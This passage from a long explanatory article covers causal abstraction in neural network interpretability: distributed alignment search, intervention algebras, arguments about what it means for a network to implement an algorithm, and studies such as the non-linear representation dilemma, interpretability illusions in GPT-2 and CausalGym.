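| Bracket | the two limits as a single value | 72% | about 60% |

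As an invented example, suppose the base question is whether 1.00 lies between 2.00 and 6.00, and the source question is whether 9.50 lies between 1.30 and 8.55. Both answers are "no". But 9.50 is above its lower limit, so if we carry that fact over to the base, the left-boundary algorithm treats 1.00 as if it were above 2.00. Since 1.00 is also below 6.00, the answer becomes "yes". Alpaca usually changed its answer in such cases when the researchers swapped the correct coordinates.

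Each variable needed only 5% to 10% of the coordinates. The results of the two boundary checks appeared about a third of the way through the network, just after the end of the price, and reappeared later at the final position, where Alpaca produces its answer. The two better algorithms had scores near their maximum in a few places and near zero elsewhere, as we would expect if the variables have definite locations. The two worse algorithms had middling scores almost everywhere.

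Wu and colleagues tested whether an alignment worked in new settings. They learned a rotation from questions about the range 5.49 to 8.49, and it worked equally well for the range 2.51 to 5.51, with 95% accuracy. Accuracy was 83% both when they put irrelevant text in front of the question and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". On 1,000 questions that Alpaca got wrong, the best score was 71%, with a similar pattern of locations, so Alpaca may use the same procedure there and narrowly miss the answer.

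These transfer tests are stronger evidence than the scores. On a copy of the model with random weights, the search reached 69% in some places, barely above the 66% from always giving the most common answer, and the alignments it found fell to 0% on every transfer test. With enough coordinates, a search can find accidental structure. Geiger and his co-authors saw the same in small random networks, where the score rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Wu and colleagues add that a perfect score identifies one correct causal structure, but there may be others. They also note that a low score doesn't rule a structure out, because the network may store it in a way no rotation can reveal.

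### Changing the network instead of the alignment

The training objective came from interchange intervention training, an earlier method that did the reverse. Researchers decide in advance which neurons should hold which variable, then change the network's weights until swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues proved in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2022) that if the error on these swaps reaches zero, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

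Their smallest example is another network for "both are true":

$$h_1 = 0.45p + 0.05q, \quad h_2 = 0.05p + 0.5q, \quad O = h_1 + h_2 - 1.$$

The network answers all four possible inputs correctly. But when the base input is $p = 0$, $q = 1$ and the first neuron's value is replaced with its value from the source input $p = 1$, $q = 0$, the algorithm gives "true" while the network outputs 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, which means "false". Of the 32 possible swaps, 26 (81.25%) succeed. A single training step on one failed swap changed the weights slightly, for instance from 0.45 to 0.5012, after which all 32 succeeded.

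The group also used the method on MQNLI, the dataset of sentences with several quantifiers, where BERT had previously reached about 90%. They took one intermediate result from the natural logic procedure, the relation between the two sentences' verb phrases (verb, adverb and object). For "every baker happily eats some stale bread" and "some angry baker does not eat some bread", the relation is forward entailment, because "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eat some bread". They trained BERT to store this relation in its vector for the first sentence's verb. When they used the vector at the sixth layer or later, BERT answered nearly 100% of the test questions correctly, and nearly 100% of swaps had the predicted effect.

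For comparison, the researchers made extra training sentences by exchanging these phrases between examples and labelling the new pairs with the algorithm. BERT trained this way also answered the test questions almost perfectly, but its interchange intervention accuracy at the chosen locations was very low. Only training on swaps of internal states made the network's computation at those locations follow the semantic theory. The researchers tested only fixed locations, and a search for distributed alignments wasn't yet available, so BERT may have stored the relation elsewhere after training on the extra sentences.

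### Interventions that depend on the old mechanism

These methods had moved ahead of the theory. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. Distributed alignment search does something else, as the 20° network shows. Suppose we set $y_1$ to 1 and leave $y_2$ alone. The neurons' new values are

$$h_1' = 0.94 - 0.34y_2, \qquad h_2' = 0.34 + 0.94y_2, \qquad \text{where } y_2 = -0.34h_1 + 0.94h_2.$$

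Neither is a constant, because $y_2$ depends on the values $h_1$ and $h_2$ that the old mechanisms would have produced.

In their 2025 paper *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues therefore extend the theory to *interventionals*, which are functions that take the old mechanisms of some variables and return new ones. An ordinary intervention is the special case that returns a constant whatever the old mechanism was.

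Their clearest example concerns whole numbers. Suppose a variable's mechanism gives 384, and we want to set its tens digit to 5. The result should be 354, but if the mechanism had given 721, it should be 751. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the old mechanism and $d$ is the tens digit of its result, the new mechanism gives

$$\mathcal{F}(\mathbf{v}) - 10d + 10 \times 5.$$

No constant does this for both numbers, although "set the tens digit to 5" is a clear instruction. The tens digit is a part of the number that we can change separately, just as $y_1$ is a part of the network's state.

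### Intervention algebras

Interventionals in general are far too permissive. An interventional on all the variables can turn a model into any other model with the same variables, so a theory that allowed every one of them would explain nothing. Geiger and colleagues keep only families of interventionals that behave like ordinary interventions, and call such a family an *intervention algebra*. They identify two properties of ordinary interventions that matter:

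- Interventions on different variables can come in either order. Setting $X$ to 1 and then $Y$ to 2 has the same result as setting $Y$ first.
- If two interventions affect the same variable, the later one wins. After we set $X$ to 1 and then to 3, $X$ is 3 and the first setting has left no trace.

Setting digits has both properties. Changing the tens digit doesn't interfere with changing the hundreds digit, and a second change to the tens digit replaces the first. Reversing a true-or-false variable is an interventional that lacks the second property. Reversing it twice restores its original value, but if the second reversal replaced the first, the result would be the same as reversing it once.

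Geiger and colleagues prove that if we start with any set of basic operations, sort them into classes and impose these two rules, the result matches the ordinary interventions on some set of variables, one for each class. These may not be the variables we began with. For whole numbers, the variables are the digits. The result makes precise the idea that a network contains variables other than its neurons.

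The paper mentions only in passing that the same structure appears in formal semantics. To interpret a formula of predicate logic that contains "for every $x$", logicians use an assignment, which gives each variable a value, and consider the assignments that differ from it only in the value of $x$. Such changes to assignments also form an intervention algebra, and every intervention algebra has the form of a system of such changes.

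### Translate first, then simplify

The theory can now handle distributed representations in two steps. The first is a *bijective translation*, a one-to-one map $\tau$ between the states of a model and the states described by a new set of variables. Because the map is one-to-one, it loses nothing and we can always reverse it. To get the translated model's mechanisms, we convert a state back to the old variables, apply the old mechanisms and convert the result:

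$$\mathcal{F}^*(\mathbf{v}^*) = \tau\big(\mathcal{F}(\tau^{-1}(\mathbf{v}^*))\big).$$

For the 20° network, the translated variables are $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the mechanisms become

$$y_1 = p, \qquad y_2 = q, \qquad O = 1.28y_1 + 0.60y_2 - 1.8.$$

The output is positive only when both variables are 1, and each variable has a single input as its cause. Every ordinary intervention on the translated model corresponds to an interventional on the original neurons. Geiger and colleagues prove that the translated model is always an exact transformation of the original, under a version of the 2017 definition that allows interventionals.

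The second step applies the constructive abstraction used in 2021 to the translated model. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call the combination *abstraction-under-translation*. Beckers and Halpern had objected that two very different models can be exact transformations of each other, so exact transformation couldn't be abstraction. A translation is reversible by design, but it only redescribes the system at the same level of detail, and all the simplification happens in the second step.

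Distributed alignment search fits this scheme, with a rotation as the translation. The separate groups that constructive abstraction requires are now groups of rotated coordinates. Beckers and Halpern's condition still applies, but to variables that researchers have to discover.

### Nested equality worked by hand

A network that someone has built for the purpose can satisfy constructive abstraction without any translation. Geiger, Harding and Icard give one for nested equality. Its inputs $x_1$ to $x_4$ are each 0 or 1, and each of its two hidden layers has four neurons:

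$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The second layer and the output are

$$g_1 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4), \quad g_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_3 + h_4 - h_1 - h_2),$$

$$g_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2), \quad g_4 = \text{ReLU}(h_3 + h_4), \quad Y = \text{ReLU}(g_1 + g_2 - 0.99g_3 - 0.99g_4).$$

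Call the two layers $\mathbf{h}$ and $\mathbf{g}$. The first two neurons of $\mathbf{h}$ add up to the distance between the first two inputs, $a = |x_1 - x_2|$, and the other two add up to $b = |x_3 - x_4|$. The second layer therefore holds $a - b$ and $b - a$, with negatives replaced by 0, followed by $a$ and $b$ themselves. In terms of these distances, the output is

$$Y = \text{ReLU}\big(|a - b| - 0.99a - 0.99b\big).$$

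An output of 0 means "true", and anything above 0 means "false". If exactly one pair differs, the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If neither or both differ, it is 0.

The algorithm has a variable $B_1$ that is 1 if the first pair matches, a variable $B_2$ that does the same for the second pair, and an output $C$ that is 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal. The alignment assigns $B_1$ to the first two neurons of $\mathbf{h}$ and $B_2$ to the other two. If the two neurons assigned to a variable are equal, they represent a match, because they can be equal only when both are 0.

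Take (1, 1, 1, 0) as the base and (0, 1, 0, 0) as the source, and give $B_1$ its value from the source.

| | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | $C$ | $\mathbf{h}$ | $\mathbf{g}$ | $Y$ | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | false |
| Source | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | false |
| Base, with $B_1$ from the source | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | true |

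In the algorithm, the swap makes both pairs count as different, so the answer becomes "true". In the network, we replace the first two neurons of the base, (0, 0), with those of the source, (0, 1). Both distances are now 1, so the second layer is (0, 0, 1, 1) and the output is ReLU(−0.99 − 0.99) = 0, which means "true". The algorithm and the network agree, although neither original input had the answer "true".

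We don't need to run the remaining swaps one by one, because the rest of the network uses the first two neurons only through their sum, $a$. This sum is 0 when $B_1$ is 1 and 1 when $B_1$ is 0, so any swap that changes $B_1$ changes $a$ to match. The same holds for $B_2$ and $b$.

With inputs of 0 and 1, the network would work without the −0.99 weights, since $|a - b|$ alone is 0 exactly when the pairs agree. The weights matter when there are more than two kinds of object. For example, if the inputs are (3, 1, 0, 5), both pairs differ but by different amounts, 2 and 5, so $|a - b|$ is 3. Subtracting 0.99 × 7 brings the total below 0, so the network still outputs "true". When both pairs differ, this works unless one pair's difference is more than 199 times the other's.

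Geiger and colleagues prove in *Causal Abstraction* that every alignment breaks down into three operations, which make up the simplifying step in the example. We first drop the four neurons of $\mathbf{g}$, which correspond to nothing in the algorithm. Then we merge the neurons of $\mathbf{h}$ in pairs. Finally, we merge values, so that (0, 1) and (1, 0) both become "different" and (0, 0) becomes "match".

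The trained network in the 2023 experiments doesn't have this tidy layout, so it needs a rotation before the same three operations can turn it into the algorithm.

### Other methods in the same terms

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues use this theory to redescribe about ten other interpretability methods. One is ablation, in which researchers disable part of a network, for example by setting its activations to zero, and see what ability the network loses. The matching high-level model has three variables: the input, the output and a switch for whether the part is disabled. The switch determines whether the output is the network's usual one or shows the expected damage. No variable stands for the concept that the part supposedly stores, so an ablation can show that a network uses a concept but not how. Another method is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a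 list of activations as a much longer list of features, few of them active at once, and is trained to rebuild the original activations from them. It would be a translation together with its inverse if it rebuilt them perfectly, but in practice it always leaves some error, so it is only an approximate transformation. Researchers still have to work out what each feature stands for.

### Beyond rotations

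Rotations can find only variables that lie along straight directions. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that such directions are enough for understanding neural networks. Geiger and colleagues worry that this is too restrictive, so their theory allows any one-to-one translation and leaves whether straight directions are enough to be tested by experiment. They define a network's features as any variables that form an intervention algebra and that such a translation can produce.

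Róbert Csordás, Potts, Christopher Manning and Geiger reported one clear exception in 2024. They trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that some of them used an "onion" representation, in which a vector's direction recorded the symbol and its length recorded the position. If a symbol occurs twice in a sequence, the vectors for both occurrences lie on the same line and differ only in length, so no rotation can give each position its own coordinates. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model.

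Other work changed the search itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) allows any learnable invertible function in place of the rotation, and reserves some coordinates for activity that doesn't affect the network's behaviour. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) keeps the rotation but scores it on swaps held out from training, which removes the advantage that the 2023 scores on nested equality had. It also returns to training a separate rotation for each number of coordinates and keeping the best.

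A more flexible translation finds more structure, but it also makes a match less informative, and at the extreme almost any algorithm can match almost any network. One practical check is whether an alignment helps to predict what a network will do with unfamiliar inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues, including Icard and Potts, which ran this check using only linear translations. On the price task, for example, the new questions might give prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The variables the researchers had located helped to predict the model's behavior on such variants, where other prediction methods could fail. Roughly speaking, the model was right when it had fitted the new question into the procedure it already used.

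## Does a successful match show that a network implements an algorithm?

When swaps inside a network have the effects that an algorithm predicts, the match is evidence that the network implements the algorithm, meaning that it carries out that computation. The more freely researchers can choose the translation between the two, the weaker this evidence is. Philosophers faced a version of this problem decades ago, when they asked what makes a physical object a computer.

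### Can a rock compute?

In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam compared the mind to an abstract machine with a set of possible states and a rule for moving between them. On the simplest account, a physical system implements such a machine if we can map the system's states to the machine's states so that the system's changes match the ones the rule gives.

This account counts far too many things as implementations. Suppose a machine alternates between states A and B, and a rock in the sun warms from 12.1 to 12.4, 12.6 and then 12.9 degrees over successive minutes. Let "A" mean "12.1 or 12.6 degrees" and "B" mean "12.4 or 12.9 degrees". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, as the machine does. Putnam turned this idea into a theorem in 1988. According to *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013), the theorem is that every ordinary open system goes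 through the steps of every finite machine of this type without inputs or outputs. John Searle made a similar claim in 1992 about any program and any sufficiently complex object.

One reply is that the mapping covers only what the rock actually did. If a cloud had passed and the temperature had been 12.2 degrees, the rock would have been in neither state. A real implementation should also get right what would have happened in other circumstances. But *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that Putnam had arguments against this reply too. Someone who may define states in any way, including as long lists joined by "or", can make the mapping cover these hypothetical cases as well.

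David Chalmers answered in 1996 by requiring more structure. In his account, a machine's state has several components, each component needs its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the machine's rules require. For example, when a three-digit binary counter goes from 011 to 100, a separate part of the device must hold each digit, and the first digit must flip because the other two are both 1. If we had reset the middle digit to 0 by hand, the first should have stayed 0. The rock doesn't meet this requirement because its single temperature has no such parts.

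### Implementation as causal abstraction

Chalmers's requirement closely resembles constructive abstraction, which also gives each variable its own part of the system. Geiger and colleagues build on this resemblance in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They propose that a system implements a computation if the computation, written as a causal model, is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. The relation holds between two causal models, so a claim that a brain implements an algorithm has to start with a causal model of the brain.

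Allowing a translation weakens Chalmers's safeguard, because the parts need to be separate only after we redescribe the system. Whether a system meets the definition therefore depends on which translations are allowed. Geiger and colleagues do not specify this in the definition, so the allowed translations might be only rotations, or every one-to-one map.

They show what is at stake with a small circuit for nested equality. The usual algorithm checks whether $B_1$ and $B_2$, which are 1 when their pairs match, are equal. The circuit has two internal variables of a different kind:

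- $D_1$ is 1 if the first pair matches.
- $D_2$ is the answer to the whole task, which the circuit computes from all four inputs in one step.

The circuit then outputs $D_2$. Nothing reads $D_1$, and no variable records whether the second pair matches. Yet the following translation turns this circuit into the usual algorithm:

$$B_1 = D_1, \qquad B_2 = 1 \text{ if } D_1 = D_2, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

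No information is lost, because we can always recover $D_1$ and $D_2$ from $B_1$ and $B_2$. In the input (1, 1, 1, 0), for example, only the first pair matches.

| | $D_1$ | $D_2$ | Circuit's output | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set $D_1$ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set $B_1$ to 0 and leave $B_2$ alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

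The circuit and the algorithm agree in every row, and they would agree for every other input and intervention. In the last row, they agree because setting $B_1$ to 0 without disturbing $B_2$ also requires changing $D_2$, and that change alone moves the output. Someone who saw only the translated variables would conclude that the circuit compares the results for the two pairs, though someone who saw the wiring would say it does not.

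Geiger and colleagues accept the odd verdict that the circuit implements the algorithm if we permit such translations. They rely on Woodward's standard for explanation. We can use the translated variables to answer every "what if" question about the algorithm, and we can change each one without disturbing the other. But they think a true claim of implementation can still be a poor explanation.

### Does it help to ask what the variables represent?

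Another way to exclude such cases is to require that a system represent the things the algorithm is about. The philosopher Jerry Fodor put this as "no computation without representation". Geiger and colleagues use three conditions that Harding summarised in 2023. An internal state represents a property in a task if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to do the task, and the state can be wrong about the property.

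Suppose a child does the equality task with shapes and faces, using the ordinary algorithm. $B_2$ carries the information that the two faces have the same expression, and the child's answer depends on it. If something set $B_2$ to 0 while both faces were smiling, $B_2$ would be wrong, and so would the child's answer.

The third condition is a problem for a theory based on matching. Suppose a network follows the algorithm except on one pair of different faces, which it treats as the same. We could write a second algorithm with a variable that means "the faces are the same, or they are this particular pair". The second algorithm matches the network perfectly, so under that algorithm the network has made no mistake. To say that the network misrepresents those faces, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm although it fits less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we might do so because the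 simpler algorithm predicts more, or because the larger system treats the answer as an error and corrects it.

The conditions also don't clearly exclude the odd circuit. If the first pair matches, setting $B_1$ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 changes the output as it should. Geiger and colleagues conclude that, in a sense, the circuit represents sameness. If a state gets its content from its causal role, a loose standard for causal roles makes the standard for representation loose too. An independent theory of representation could be stricter, but it would have to rest on more than what we can control by intervening.

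### Any algorithm, any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem goes far beyond odd little circuits. The four researchers, at ETH Zürich and EPFL in Switzerland, considered translations that may be any one-to-one map of each layer's activations, followed by a constructive abstraction. They showed that if a network meets five conditions, every algorithm that solves the task matches the network perfectly under some such translation:

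1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, for each possible answer, some list of activations leads to that answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The match covers interventions that use values from other inputs, as interchange interventions do.

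An invented example illustrates the proof. Suppose a network adds three numbers in some unknown way, and we want to "find" the partial sum $x + y$ in one of its layers. By the second condition, the layer's activations identify the input, so we can choose a translation with two coordinates, one for $x + y$ and one for a serial number that stands for the whole input. The base (1, 3, 5) becomes (4, no. 135) and the source (4, 5, 6) becomes (9, no. 456). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (9, no. 135).

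No input produces this combination, because input no. 135 has a partial sum of 4, so we can choose which activations the combination stands for. The algorithm's answer is 9 + 5 = 14, so we pick activations that make the network output 14, which exist by the third condition. If we do the same for every base and source, all the swaps succeed. We could have "found" $y + z$ equally well. The result does not depend on the network's own procedure, because we did the addition ourselves when we built the translation.

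Semanticists know this difficulty. Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to old arguments, like Zadrozny's, that compositionality is trivial.

### What flexible maps find in untrained networks

A theorem that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find one. They repeated the Stanford experiment on nested equality with three kinds of map: one that leaves the neurons as they are, a linear one like that of distributed alignment search, and a non-linear one. The non-linear map was itself a neural network that can run exactly backwards. They scored each map on swaps held out from its training.

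With linear maps, the match with the usual algorithm became much worse in the third layer, as in the original study. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated which layers held the variables. Even in untrained networks with random weights, the most flexible map reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80%.

The larger experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The task was to complete a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one internal variable, recording whether the giver was the first or the second person named. With random weights, models of every size matched it perfectly. The two smallest models failed to learn the task even after full training. The algorithm could still be aligned with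 them, though less well than before training. By contrast, the largest model's scores for linear maps rose roughly as it learned the task.

These random networks fail the theorem's fifth condition, since they don't solve the task, so the experiments go further than the proof. In an ordinary test of behaviour such a network would be eliminated at once. A more worrying case is a network that does solve the task but by another procedure. Sutter and colleagues built one on purpose. Write $P$, $Q$ and $R$ for whether each of three pairs of objects matches. Two algorithms compute the same answer:

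$$(P \text{ and } Q) \text{ or } (Q \text{ and } R), \qquad\qquad Q \text{ and } (P \text{ or } R).$$

The first algorithm stores the two bracketed "and" results, and the second stores $Q$ and "$P$ or $R$". The researchers used the Stanford group's interchange intervention training to make a network store the first algorithm's variables in its second layer. In that layer, linear maps gave the first algorithm a perfect score and the second about 75%. When they trained a network on the second algorithm instead, the second scored perfectly and the first about 65%. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored perfectly or nearly so on both networks, so only the linear maps clearly distinguished the algorithm each network had been trained to implement.

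Geiger and colleagues reply that the maps in the theorem are gerrymandered and very hard to find, and that even reversible networks could not learn them. This holds for only one of the three algorithms in the equality experiment. That algorithm stores the identity of the first object, and its score stayed near 50%. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training data from 1.28 million swaps to 1,000, the map fitted more than 99% of them, which suggests that it lacked the capacity to memorise the larger set. The flexible maps for the other two algorithms were easy enough to learn.

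The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, while unrestricted maps can find any variable we look for. A method that assumes networks store variables along straight directions cannot also test that assumption. Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing case by case, and using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear storage. Their intuition is that the linear results on Pythia are the right ones, but they say they cannot justify it formally.

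### Can a linear map mislead too?

Two years earlier, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had argued that even a single straight direction can give a false picture. Their smallest example is a network that returns its input unchanged. For an input $x$, it has three middle neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = x, \quad h_2 = 0, \quad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

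The third neuron alone seems to determine the output. The first is *disconnected*, because nothing downstream uses its value. The second is *dormant*, because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

Now suppose we swap along the direction that weights the first two neurons equally, with 1 as the base input and 5 as the source. The sum $h_1 + h_2$ is 1 in the base and 5 in the source, so the swap adds 2 to each neuron. The base activations (1, 0, 1) become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the source. By the usual test, this direction stores the input. But the disconnected neuron supplied the information and the dormant one changed the output, as $D_1$ and $D_2$ did in the equality circuit.

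Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model, on the task of completing sentences about two people. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Some components in layers 7 and 8 signal which position the repeated name had, and later components use that signal to copy the other name. The 3,072 neurons in layer 8 lie between these two groups but contribute almost nothing. They affect the rest of the model only through 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 directions among them are disconnected.

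The researchers used distributed alignment search to find one direction for the position signal in this block and another in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every component adds its output. They then swapped states between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The middle column shows what percentage of the model's preference for the right name the swap removed. At 100% the model is undecided on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name.

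| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the layer-8 block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

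Swapping the whole block did not weaken the model's preference, but swapping one direction within it removed nearly half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared without the direction's disconnected part, which has no effect by itself. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. It was also close to the separately computed direction that later components are most sensitive to. Makelov and colleagues therefore do not reject the method, but they want further evidence before anyone treats a direction it finds as part of the model's mechanism.

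The suspect direction fails by the Stanford group's own measure anyway, since it changed only 4.2% of answers. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to the same task, so one can matter without changing the model's answer. The objection does not apply to their second study, on facts, because the answers did change. They swapped states between sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and directions in blocks of neurons made the model give the other city. The effect again disappeared without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole block did almost nothing.

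Wu, Geiger and other members of the Stanford group published a reply in 2024. As Sutter and colleagues summarise it, they argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the swaps, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causation. The small network illustrates the second point. Let $p = h_1 + h_2$ and $q = h_1 - h_2$. Since $2h_2 = p - q$, the output is

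$$y = p - q + h_3.$$

In ordinary use all three terms equal $x$, so the network computes $x - x + x$. We can say that $h_3$ carries the input while $p$ and $q$ cancel, or that $p$ carries it while $q$ and $h_3$ cancel. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that the distinction in this example is artificial, because a rotation exchanges the two roles.

They maintain that GPT-2 is different because redescribing it in this way would require mixing the activations of separate components, such as a block of neurons and the residual stream. That is a reasonable way to distinguish the cases, but it relies on the network's architecture, which the definition of abstraction under translation does not mention. The suspect direction is a cause if a cause is whatever would change the output when we intervene on it, but it is a poor guide to the route the information took when nobody intervened.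 The two sides overlapped, since the version of the critique that appeared at a machine learning conference in 2024 lists Geiger as a co-author.

### Does a real mechanism predict new behaviour?

Geiger and colleagues propose judging a match by what it predicts. They argue that we hardly ever want to explain one fixed list of inputs and outputs. We see a small sample of what a system does and want to know what it will do in other cases or after more training, and the task itself usually has no sharp boundary. For example, if the child really compares the two pairs and can tell "up" from "down", the child should manage the task with arrows instead of faces, because only one judgement of sameness is new and the rest of the procedure can stay as it was.

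The odd equality circuit gives no reason to expect this. Its $D_1$ could learn to judge arrows perfectly without improving the answer, because nothing reads it. An algorithm will predict behaviour on new inputs only if the states that carry its variables are part of how the system normally works, so that new inputs set them to the right values.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* by trying to predict whether a language model would answer correctly on tasks that involved manipulating symbols, retrieving knowledge and following instructions. One method, *counterfactual simulation*, checks whether the key variables of the algorithm are present when the model processes the input. The other, *value probing*, reads the values of those variables and uses them to predict whether the answer will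 be correct.

Huang and colleagues scored each method by the chance that it ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. Both methods did well on inputs like those the researchers had used to develop them. On unfamiliar kinds of input, both did better than methods that use features of the model without regard to their causal role. This is good evidence that the variables that swaps locate can be more than artefacts of the search. It doesn't settle the dilemma, because the researchers didn't try flexible maps for comparison.

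An appendix by Sutter and colleagues comes closer to that comparison. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When the researchers used entirely different names for training and testing, the flexible map no longer found any match in the random 410-million-weight model. In the trained model, the flexible map still matched perfectly and the linear one fairly well. The perfect scores on random networks had apparently depended on familiar names. This favours the proposal of Geiger and colleagues, although the evidence comes from one task and one size of model.

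But new inputs do not remove every false match. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording, and the suspect direction in GPT-2 still worked. They found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. Such a direction works on new names as well as old ones because it relies on two general facts about the network. Some idle activity tracks the position of the names, and later components respond to a signal the block does not normally send. Their other checks, removing the disconnected part and swapping the whole block, did detect it.

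The two algorithms for $P$, $Q$ and $R$ give the same answer to every input, so no test of accuracy can favour one over the other, however unfamiliar the inputs. But they would lead to different mistakes. If a network wrongly stores "$P$ and $Q$" as true when neither pair matches, it will answer "true". If it wrongly stores "$P$ or $R$" as true in the same situation, it will still answer "false", because $Q$ is false. Predictions about errors, like those of Huang and colleagues, could therefore distinguish the algorithms.

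## Do the hypotheses tested on language models still come from linguistics?

Researchers must propose an algorithm before they can test it with a swap inside a network. The algorithms proposed for MoNLI and MQNLI came from natural logic, and in 2021 Geiger and colleagues expected linguistics and cognitive science to supply more. Those fields have since supplied hypotheses about grammar, but much smaller ones. A typical one has a single yes-or-no variable, whereas the procedure behind MQNLI had 14 intermediate results. Other studies test algorithms that any programmer could write, such as the Alpaca study's comparisons of a price with its limits.

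### Twenty-nine grammatical contrasts

Psycholinguists use the SyntaxGym tests to check whether a language model gives grammatical continuations a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. For example, the model should rate "is" as more likely than "are" after "the author near the senators", and the reverse after "the authors near the senators". *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) adapts 28 of these tests for swaps and adds a new one.

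They used distributed alignment search with a single coordinate, which means finding one direction $\mathbf{a}$, of length 1, in the network's state at a particular word and layer. The swap is

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h}_b + (\mathbf{h}_s \cdot \mathbf{a} - \mathbf{h}_b \cdot \mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{a}.$$

The intervention moves the base state along $\mathbf{a}$ until its component in that direction equals the source state's, and leaves the rest unchanged. If the base has "author", the source has "authors", and the network now predicts "are", then $\mathbf{a}$ encodes whether the subject is singular or plural.

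The score is a log odds-ratio:

$$\ln\left(\frac{P(\text{is})}{P(\text{are})}\ \text{before the swap} \times \frac{P(\text{are})}{P(\text{is})}\ \text{after it}\right).$$

Suppose "is" is 40 times as likely as "are" before the swap, and "are" is 20 times as likely as "is" afterwards. The score is ln(40 × 20), or about 6.7. A score of 0 means no effect. Unlike interchange intervention accuracy, this score can be high even when the network's answer stays the same. If odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of "is" fall to 2 to 1, the score is about 6.2, but the network still prefers "is".

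Arora and his co-authors compared seven ways of finding a direction in Pythia models of different sizes. They then repeated the test with two arbitrary words, "dog" and "give", as the continuations the swap should produce. There is no reason for a network to connect these words with whether a subject is singular or plural, so a method that does as well on them as on the real continuations is forcing the output. The table gives average scores for the largest model, which has 6.9 billion weights.

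| Method | Score on the real continuations | Advantage over arbitrary words |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between average states | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

(The advantage can exceed the score because a swap can make the arbitrary word less likely.) Distributed alignment search has by far the largest effect, but it gets most of that effect on nonsense tasks too, so a high score means little without a control.

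One of the 29 tests concerns "any". A sentence that begins "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but one that begins "The athlete" needs "some". In a Pythia model with a billion weights, information about the first word moves to "that", then to "has", then to "landed", where the model uses it. Early in training, the information went almost directly to "landed", and the intermediate stops appeared later, in distinct stages.

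Natural logic offers an explanation for this contrast: "any", like "ever", mostly appears in downward positions. But the test compares only "no" with "the", so it cannot distinguish a variable for downward positions from a variable for the word "no". The experiment therefore used sentences from linguistics without testing the linguistic explanation of them.

### One mechanism for seven constructions?

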